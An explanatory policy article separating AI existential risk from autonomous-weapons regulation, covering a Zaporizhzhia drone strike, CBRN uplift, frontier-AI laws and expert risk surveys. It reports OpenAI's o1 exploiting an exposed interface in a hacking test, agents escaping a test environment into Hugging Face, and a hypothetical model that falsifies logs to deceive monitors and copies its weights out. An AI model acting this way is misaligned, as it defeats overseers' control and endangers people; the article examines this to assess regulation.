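# Existential Risk from AI and the Regulation of AI Weapons

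## What do "killer AI" and "existential risk" mean in policy debates?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The regulation of AI weapons is a separate field, in which governments negotiate over how far armed forces may let machines select and attack targets. Journalists and campaigners often conflate the two by using phrases such as "killer AI" and "killer robots". Some people have campaigned on both, but the laws and negotiations are mostly different.

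"Killer AI" covers three dangers. The first is a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. The second is an AI model that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The third is loss of control, the specialist term for an AI system acting outside human control when people cannot readily regain it. A rule against one of these usually does little about the other two, because a different actor causes the harm in each case.

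### Three cases

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone on its way to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, crashed into a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators said human operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station and then find its exact target on its own, most likely the propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, The New York Times).

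The investigators examined wreckage and found that the drones had cameras but no antennas. None of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting radio signals. They contained Jetson Orin modules, minicomputers that the American chip company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. Officials said the module from the attack was unencrypted, so they could read the terrain images the drone used to navigate and the code specifying which objects it should recognise and strike. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs the reporters sent showed a Jetson Orin, but those photographs came from two other drones that had failed to explode. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by the Russian news outlet, notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the article. The evidence is therefore fairly good that Russia was flying self-targeting drones over the city, but weaker that this drone was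 one of them, because only one side in the war has examined its code. Even on the Ukrainian account, the drone hit a wall and did not select the three people who died.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. The claim is limited to Russian drones and documented civilian deaths. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an earlier Ukrainian test in which drones reportedly had full authority to select and kill. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it.

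An armed force that uses this kind of weapon causes the harm and intends to destroy something, though it may not intend to kill the people who die.

The second danger is that a person who wants a weapon of mass destruction will get help from AI in making one. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company, described an experiment with software they normally used to avoid toxic compounds. They reversed the scoring so that it favoured toxicity. In under six hours the program proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX. The team made none of them, and anyone seeking a weapon would still have to find the ingredients, carry out the synthesis and disperse the product. Policy debates therefore focus on "uplift", meaning how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than with the other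 tools available. In these cases the user intends the harm, but the model's developer normally does not.

In the third case, nobody intends it. A minor example dates from 2024, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tested a model in its o1 series on a hacking exercise. The model was supposed to break into a practice server and read a hidden text, but the server failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that engineers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the server with a command that printed the text. OpenAI judged the episode harmless. People who fear loss of control worry that far more capable systems would work around humans trying to stop them, much as this model worked around the broken server.

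### Catastrophic, existential and frontier

Most laws on dangerous AI concern catastrophic risk, a broad category that legislators often define by a number of deaths or an amount of damage. Existential risk is the small part of that category that covers human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would be catastrophic but not existential if the survivors rebuilt. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia were neither catastrophic in this sense nor existential. An official who promises to address "catastrophic risk" may therefore not be promising to do anything about extinction.

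"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can leave the frontier without changing. Worries about uplift and loss of control centre on frontier models because both dangers grow with general ability. Autonomous weapons do not need frontier models. Nvidia described the module in the Russian drones as a consumer-grade product for students, developers and startups. Neither a law on frontier models nor a treaty on autonomous weapons would cover both that drone and a chatbot that explains how to grow a pathogen.

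### Who picks the target

The pilot of a remotely operated drone watches through its camera and decides what to hit. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention once a human has activated it. This is the definition used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. Diplomats in Geneva have negotiated their own wording. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), sensors measure heat, shape, movement or a radar signal, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of, for example, a type of military vehicle. The user knows the profile but not which object will match it, or exactly when and where.

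A weapon can meet this definition without using AI. Landmines do, and the ICRC treats them as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a crew could aim also meet it. These guns are usually "supervised", meaning a human watches in real time and can cancel the attack, but they are still autonomous because they fire unless someone stops them. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons in use today have a human supervisor, and most operate only where there are no civilians.

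Many drones in Ukraine use AI for the last stretch of flight but fall outside the ICRC's definition because a pilot has already chosen the target. The Zaporizhzhia drones are a borderline case. Humans chose the station, but if the Ukrainian account is right, the machine selected the object within it, which would meet the definition. However, Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the fatal drone to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool" that had learned in virtual reality to track specific objects.

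The definition also excludes decision-support systems, which propose targets or plans to humans, who formally make the decision. The difference from an autonomous weapon is clear on paper, but in practice it depends on how much time the human has and whether he or she ever rejects a proposal, which outsiders can rarely see. A News, a Turkish broadcaster, noted in its account of the Geneva talks that public information does not always show how much humans were involved in a particular attack.

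### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons. Four of its duties come up repeatedly in debates about these weapons.

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians who take no direct part in the fighting or at civilian objects.
- Proportionality: nobody may launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
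- Precaution: those who plan and carry out an attack must do everything feasible to check the target, to keep civilian harm to a minimum and to call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.
- Legal review: a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances.

The duty to review whether a new weapon is legal applies to states that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC argues that a state must repeat the review if machine learning later changes how the weapon selects or attacks its targets.

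These duties fall on people, and they are hard to carry out without knowing what the weapon will hit. The ICRC says that a commander activating the weapon must judge every strike it could make across the whole area and time it is active. This may be possible for an enemy submarine or radar station, which is military by nature and stays so. It is harder for a utility truck that soldiers have borrowed, because the truck is a lawful target only while they use it, and a similar truck full of fleeing civilians can match the same profile. Strikes on people are even harder to judge, because a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one about to shoulder it may look much alike to a sensor, and a wounded fighter can gain legal protection within seconds.

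Some experts draw the opposite conclusion. Kramer reports that they want future weapons to carry AI, because a munition that can examine what lies below it before striking, even imperfectly, is safer than an artillery shell, which cannot. The argument is fair when AI weapons are compared with shells, but weaker when they are compared with piloted drones, because a pilot can also look and can judge what he or she sees.

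In Zaporizhzhia, the first legal problem was the operators' conduct, before any autonomy was involved. A petrol station is a civilian object unless it contributes to military action at the time, and if in doubt, the attacker must presume it is civilian. If this one had no military use, sending any drone to attack it was unlawful, whether a person or a machine chose the tank as the target.

### Four kinds of rule

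Governments and companies respond to all three dangers with instruments of very different strength.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States that choose to join | Binds those states | The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers |
| UN General Assembly resolution | UN member states, by vote | Generally a recommendation | The October 2026 text that called for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons |
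| Political declaration | Governments that endorse it | A public promise with no legal duty | The Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, November 2023 |
| Company policy | One company | Normally none, and the company can rewrite it | Google's AI Principles, 2018 |

News reports often confuse the first two rows. A News reports that in October 2026, 163 states backed the resolution in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The vote did not oblige any of them to change a weapon. A protocol under the CCW could create such duties, but CCW decisions need consensus, and in November 2026 the parties extended their expert talks to 2028 without settling whether the result will be binding. Google's principles illustrate the last row. In 2018 the company promised not to build AI for weapons, and in February 2025 it removed the promise.

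### Two campaigns

The weapons debate came first. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots* in November 2012, and a coalition of such groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. According to the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's *Towards a Movement position on autonomous weapons*, 2013 was also the year the Movement first called on states to consider the humanitarian impact of these weapons and the year talks began under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

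AI researchers joined in on 28 July 2015 with an open letter, released at a conference in Buenos Aires. *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reports more than 1,700 signatures from AI and robotics researchers in the first days. Stop Killer Robots, as the campaign now calls itself, put the number at 3,037 by January 2016, with over 17,000 other endorsers. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) predicted that such weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades". The signatories expected the weapons to become cheap enough for every significant military power to mass-produce, and then to reach terrorists and warlords. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond "meaningful human control", and exempted cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. Eleven years later, the price of the Jetson module bears out their prediction about cost.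 The Zaporizhzhia case is not evidence either way about their fear of terrorists getting the weapons. The letter does not mention extinction.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a one-sentence statement, dated 30 May 2023, solely about extinction risk: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies that build frontier models. No leader of Meta signed. The sentence was short enough for people with quite different fears to sign. It proposes no particular law and does not explain how AI would cause extinction. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, described some pathways to reporters, including the use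 of AI to create bioweapons (Bova, 2023, *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*). "Extinction risk" in this debate can therefore mean the second danger as well as the third.

The two campaigns shared some supporters, and one organisation in particular linked them. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, presented the 2015 letter with his colleague Toby Walsh and signed the 2023 statement. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, helped to organise the 2015 letter and made *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film against autonomous weapons. It did not issue the extinction statement, but two months earlier it had published its own letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, objected that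 this letter passed over harms that AI was already doing. In October 2025 the institute went further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. This prohibition would fall mainly on the companies whose heads had signed the extinction statement. The institute also still advocates a treaty on autonomous weapons, which would constrain armed forces.

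## What do laws and official documents say about AI causing human extinction?

The laws that regulate frontier AI in the European Union, California and New York refer to "systemic" or "catastrophic" risk and do not mention human extinction. The word "extinction" appears mostly in documents that do not bind AI companies, such as expert reports, speeches and bills that have not passed. Other texts describe loss of control but not its possible consequences, and the main American strategy does not address the subject.

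The wording matters because companies have to act on it. A developer that must assess the risk of 51 deaths does not have to assess whether AI could kill everyone.

### Texts that name extinction

In December 2022, the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. The Act defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" and orders federal officials to assess such risks over the next thirty years. It lists pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids, but covers AI only under "emerging technologies". The duties fall on the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency, so the Act requires nothing of AI companies.

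Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Developers of the most powerful models would have to put them through a Department of Energy testing programme before release or pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would estimate the likelihood of loss of control and help Congress judge whether AI could pose existential threats to humanity. The bill defines loss of control loosely enough to include a system departing from its operators' rules, which chatbots do every day. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

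The fullest official discussion is in the International AI Safety Report. About 100 experts write the report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, and more than 30 governments and international bodies nominated its advisory panel. The first full edition, published in January 2025, said that some experts considered it credible that losing control of AI could lead to "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity". The second edition, published in February 2026, describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The experts disagreed widely about how likely this was, but judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause it. The report makes no policy recommendations and has no legal force.

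The experts reached that judgement five months before agents built by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The episode shows that AI systems can leave the environment where their developers put them, which is one step in the scenario. It does not meet the experts' definition, because Hugging Face defended itself.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework comes closer to naming extinction than the Western laws do. A national standards committee that works under the country's internet regulator published version 2.0 in September 2025. One of its principles is to prevent loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival and development, and to keep AI under human control. The first version, a year earlier, had already described a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and tries to seize power from people. The framework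 is non-binding guidance. China's binding AI rules cover areas such as algorithms, training data and the labelling of AI-generated content.

According to GDN Online, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council that he shared industry insiders' concerns that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*, the UN's summary of a September 2025 Security Council debate, also mentions an existential threat, but the speakers there feared misuse and weaponisation, especially by armed forces.

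### The Security Council briefing

On 23 September 2026, France convened a Security Council briefing at which the heads of AI companies used starker language than most of the governments. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said poorly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said "We could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent" (Reuters, *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks as systems grow more powerful*).

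Their requests were more modest than their warnings. Amodei asked for common global standards for testing models for loss of control and misuse (Yeni Şafak, *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*). Bengio wanted governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Licensing would go further than any of the laws described below, because a government could refuse to grant a licence.

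Governments disagreed on whether to act. Borenstein and Peltz quote Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as telling the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development "or to constrain it with new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted closer international cooperation that gave equal weight to development and security, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

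The UN Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, but a briefing creates no legal duties. The United States could veto a binding resolution on AI, and Kratsios's speech suggests it would. The Council first discussed AI in 2023 and has done so every year since, so this meeting differed from earlier ones mainly in who spoke and how bluntly they spoke.

By 28 September some heads of state had issued a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Brakel (2026) responded to it for the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems with little or no human involvement.

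### Britain: from remote risk to tipping point

British officials discussed extinction more openly in 2023 than most governments do now. A government discussion paper published before that year's AI Safety Summit said there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI systems that people failed to control, but that many experts thought this very unlikely. In February 2024, a House of Lords committee was more confident, judging it almost certain that existential risks would not materialise within three years and highly likely that they would not within ten.

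Ministers have since become more alarmed, but they usually avoid the word "extinction". In September 2025 David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, told the Security Council that "superintelligence is on the horizon". In *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, he listed the dangers of new chemical and biological weapons, disinformation, miscalculation and escalation, but not extinction or loss of control. By July 2026 Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, was urging governments not to wait for "an AI equivalent of Hiroshima", according to The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK's Cooper warns* (2026). Her successor, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council in September that companies could not be left alone to prevent "disaster from befalling the world". He proposed testing, transparency and stronger defences against AI-enabled incidents, according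 to the FCDO's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The strongest official British text so far is a letter of 29 November 2026 from the AI Security Institute (2026), the government body that tests frontier models, to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Its staff believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The passage Burnham read to MPs ends with "potentially significant consequences for harm", which could mean almost any harm from a serious cyberattack upwards.

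Burnham told Parliament's Liaison Committee the next day that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails he wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to accept in a "Manchester Compact". People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check on developers, and the public must be confident that AI is a force for good. The statement does not mention extinction.

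Burnham did not want to be a "doom-monger", according to the Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*, and he told the committee that it was not "all doom". He also wants both AI investment and an agreement that includes the United States, which gives him reasons to speak of control rather than extinction. None of these statements puts a legal duty on a company, though Burnham has asked AI firms to be transparent and has offered them the institute's expertise.

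### From "catastrophic" to a number

The word "catastrophic" entered international AI diplomacy in November 2023, when 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and names "unintended issues of control" as one source. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* noted that the text did not mention AI takeover or everyone dying. Legislators later reused the declaration's language.

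The preamble to the EU's AI Act of 2024 mentions unintended issues of control. The binding articles concern "systemic risk", meaning large-scale effects that the most capable general-purpose models could have on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act doesn't define this scale by a number of deaths. The closest it comes is the preamble's mention of a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city". A model is presumed to fall under these rules once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros).

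The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four systemic risks:

- CBRN attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model";
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

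The Code lists deception, self-replication, self-improvement and power-seeking among the possible causes of loss of control. This is the most precise official definition of the danger, and it covers the condition most people who fear extinction have in mind, but it does not mention what might follow from it. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties bind companies whether or not they sign. The Code gives signatories a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act.

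California's legislators chose a number. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

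- given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Under SB 53, loss of control can therefore lead to a catastrophe but does not count as one in itself. A model that escaped and hurt nobody would fall below the law's harm threshold unless it threatened to cause that much harm. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, just as the EU AI Act excludes military uses.

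New York's RAISE Act now has the same definition almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), and enforcement begins on 1 January 2027. Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed on a mixture of the two, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

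Both states lowered the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe while drafting their laws. An early California Assembly analysis of SB 53 gives the threshold as more than 100 people, and a later one gives more than 50. New York's original RAISE bill covered "critical harm" to 100 or more people, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. It would also have barred a company from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. The replacement article in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* omits this ban, which was the only provision that could have kept a model off the market because of that risk.

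### A strategy that leaves it out

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*, does not discuss human extinction or AI escaping human control. Its section on frontier risks covers national security, chiefly cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The plan says that developers poorly understand the inner workings of their models, and it proposes research on interpretability and control, partly because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. That research could also reduce the risk of losing control of AI, although the plan justifies it on other grounds. The plan is executive policy and imposes no safety duties on developers.

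The omission fits what the administration has said since. In September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, Reuters reported, though he also said the government would watch the technology closely.

| Text | Date | Legal force | Wording | Treatment of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act (US) | December 2022 | Binds federal officials only | Risk of "human extinction" | Names it |
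| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | None | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Replaces it with catastrophe |
| EU AI Act | 2024; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Binds companies | "Systemic risk" | Replaces it with a broader category |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Voluntary, but a way to comply with the Act | Inability to "direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Reduces it to loss of control |
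| US AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Executive policy | National security risks | Omits it |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | Guidance | Loss of control that threatens human survival | Names it in other words |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US bill) | Introduced September 2025 | None unless it passes | Loss of control; existential threats to humanity | Names it |
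| SB 53 (California) | Signed September 2025; in force since January 2026 | Binds companies | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Replaces it with catastrophe |
| International AI Safety Report | February 2026 | None | AI operating outside anyone's control | Treats it as a disputed outcome of loss of control |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Amended March 2026; enforceable from January 2027 | Binds companies | Same threshold as SB 53 | Replaces it with catastrophe |
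| Security Council briefing | 23 September 2026 | None | "A risk to humanity as a whole" (Amodei) | Named by some speakers, rejected as grounds for global rules by the US |
| AI Security Institute letter (UK) | 29 November 2026 | Advice to the prime minister | Capabilities outrunning oversight and control | Reduces it to loss of control |

### What each law would require as control slips away

A hypothetical case shows how these definitions work. In spring 2027, a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It has signed the EU Code and intends to sell the model in the United States and Europe. For now, only its own engineers use the model, to help program its successor.

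The company already has duties, even though nothing has gone wrong. SB 53 requires it to publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use every three months, or on another schedule it chooses. New York requires much the same, but the framework must describe the company's approach "in detail", and a state office must agree to any different schedule. The company must also have filed a disclosure statement before developing the model in New York.

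Neither state requires a transparency report on this model yet, because the requirement starts when a company makes a model available to others. A company could therefore keep its most dangerous system in-house for months without publishing anything specific about it.

The EU asks for more at this stage. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks. Under the Code, it may continue development only if it judges those risks acceptable. The company writes its own criteria for "acceptable", though the EU's AI Office can challenge them.

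The model then starts to get out of control. It falsifies a log to hide its actions from the monitoring system. A week later, it copies its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to a rented server. The copy disrupts a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. Further failures over the following days bring the death toll to 60.

| Event | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
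| The model deceives its monitors | Report within 15 days, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Report within 72 hours, on the same condition | No incident report, but the company must reconsider the risk |
| It copies its weights to an outside server | No separate report until someone is hurt | No separate report until someone is hurt | Report within 5 days |
| One patient dies | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 10 days, or 2 if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption |
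| Deaths reach 60 | Same deadline | Same deadline | No new threshold |

Both American laws also set a 24-hour deadline for telling an appropriate authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Deception is the only event on this list that the American laws make reportable before anyone is hurt. If the model had got out through a security gap that engineers left open, as o1 did in OpenAI's hacking exercise, there might have been no deception and so no incident to report, even with a copy of the model running on someone else's server. The EU Code is better designed here because it makes the escape itself reportable. New York's shorter deadline also matters, since a model that can copy itself could do a great deal in California's 15 days.

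The threshold of more than 50 deaths mainly determines which risks a company has to look for. Crossing it changes almost nothing about reporting, because both state laws already require a company to report a loss of control that injures one person.

The penalties are mostly for failing to meet reporting requirements or keep commitments. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones if it fails to report, makes false statements or breaks its own framework. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. For this company, $1 million is 0.05% of annual revenue. The EU can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so its maximum fine would be about $60 million. The Commission can also require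 a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The RAISE Act gives the victims' families no right to sue, but they could still sue under ordinary law.

Elsewhere, the same events would create fewer legal duties or none. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require testing before release, but this model had not been released. Britain would rely on the company's cooperation with the AI Security Institute.

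### Why drafters count deaths

A numerical threshold lets a company work out whether a law covers a risk and lets a court check the answer afterwards. SB 53 reflects the same concerns. When California's Department of Technology reviews each year who counts as a frontier developer, it must consider whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify it. "Could cause extinction" would fail both tests because there are no past cases to compare with, experts disagree about the odds, and no court would exist after an extinction to rule on it.

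Disasters that kill about fifty people are also familiar, such as plane crashes and chemical plant explosions. A legislator who thinks extinction is science fiction can still vote to prevent a disaster of that size. Anything that kills everyone also kills more than 50 people, so a company that took the duty seriously would have to examine many of the routes to extinction. This is a good argument for the threshold, and probably the main reason people with very different fears can support the same bill.

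However, California's SB 53 imposes the same duties for a risk of 51 deaths as for a risk to everyone, even though legislators wrote in its preamble that developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Companies may set several tiers of risk themselves. A firm could therefore comply while concentrating on accidents that would kill hundreds, which are easier to model and test for, and giving little attention to ones from which humanity could not recover.

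The words "single incident" exclude slower routes. If companies and governments handed decisions to AI systems over a decade until people could no longer take back control, there might be no incident and no deaths for years. The EU Code is better on this point because it addresses whether people can still direct and shut down a model. But it applies to one model at a time, and such a change might not be caused by any single model.

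Computing thresholds can also miss dangerous models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply above 10^26 operations, so neither would cover a smaller model that developers trained more efficiently. California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

The least settled part of the definition is how likely a risk must be. It must be "foreseeable and material" to count, but neither state specifies a probability. A one-in-10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to an average of 800,000 deaths, far more than the 50 in the definition. A company's lawyers could still argue that such a small chance is immaterial, or that something that has never happened is not foreseeable. No court has ruled on the question yet.

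## Should governments act on a danger as uncertain as extinction?

Governments have good reason to pay for cheap measures against extinction from AI, such as safety research and incident reporting, even if the risk is very small. The case for expensive measures, such as halting work on more capable models, is weaker because it depends on estimates that nobody can check. People disagree mostly about how much to trust a probability for something that has never happened, and about how much time governments would have to respond.

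### The case for acting early

Governments usually make a technology safer after it has killed people. After a plane crash, for example, investigators study the wreckage and regulators change the rules, so later aircraft crash less often. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, argue that existential risks call for prevention instead, because humanity could not recover from the failure or learn from it. A government that waited for proof would get it too late to act, whereas one that made a rule too strict could later repeal it.

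Governments also have a reason not to leave the decision to companies. A company that releases a dangerous model keeps the profit but bears only a tiny part of the harm. Shulman and Thornley add in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the developer most likely to release a risky system is the one that most underestimates the danger. If ten companies could each build such a system and nine held back, everyone's safety would still depend on the tenth company's judgement.

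The fact that extinction is irreversible does not by itself justify government action. People can imagine countless ways for humanity to end, and a government that acted on all of them would have no time for anything else. Some measures against AI would also be hard to undo. A worldwide system for monitoring computers, for example, might outlast the danger that justified it. Supporters of action therefore also need to show that extinction from AI is likely enough to take seriously, and they usually rely on experts' estimates.

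### What experts estimate

The largest recent survey is by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. The group collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

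The main question in the 2023 round of the survey, as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), was how likely advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more, and he concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. That describes the answers fairly, but about three quarters of respondents still gave at least 1%, and no regulator would approve an aircraft with a 1% chance of killing everyone on board.

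The 10% figure covers more than extinction, so someone who expects humans to survive under the permanent rule of machines could also give a high answer. The question also sets no deadline. The organisers think researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences that supplied the addresses.

Wording can also change the answers a great deal. In the same survey, the typical answer was 2042 for when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for when they could take over every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the selection of who replies. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction in this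 way promotes the idea. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies to some of these doubts. The organisers randomly gave respondents different versions of the extinction question, and in 2023 all three versions produced a median of 5% or 10%. This shows that the exact wording matters little here, but it does not answer Scientific American's objection, because every version mentioned extinction.

Other groups give very different numbers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* mentions a tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute in which specialists in 2022 gave a median estimate of near 3% for extinction from AI this century. "Superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, gave 0.38%, and months of argument between the two groups hardly narrowed the gap. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave an average of 50.5% before the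 event began, but that figure mainly reflects who attends such events.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about catastrophe rather than extinction. It surveyed them in three rounds so that they could revise their answers after seeing their colleagues' reasoning. Journalists sometimes cite its results beside the extinction figures, but its threshold is far lower. It counts losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe even if nobody dies, and Hurricane Katrina did more damage than that.

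| Who answered | When | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,580 AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similar permanent disempowerment, no deadline | Median 10%; middle half from 1% to 25% |
| Specialists in the forecasting tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| 272 experts from 37 countries | Late 2025 | A catastrophe such as over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, by 2030 | More than 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

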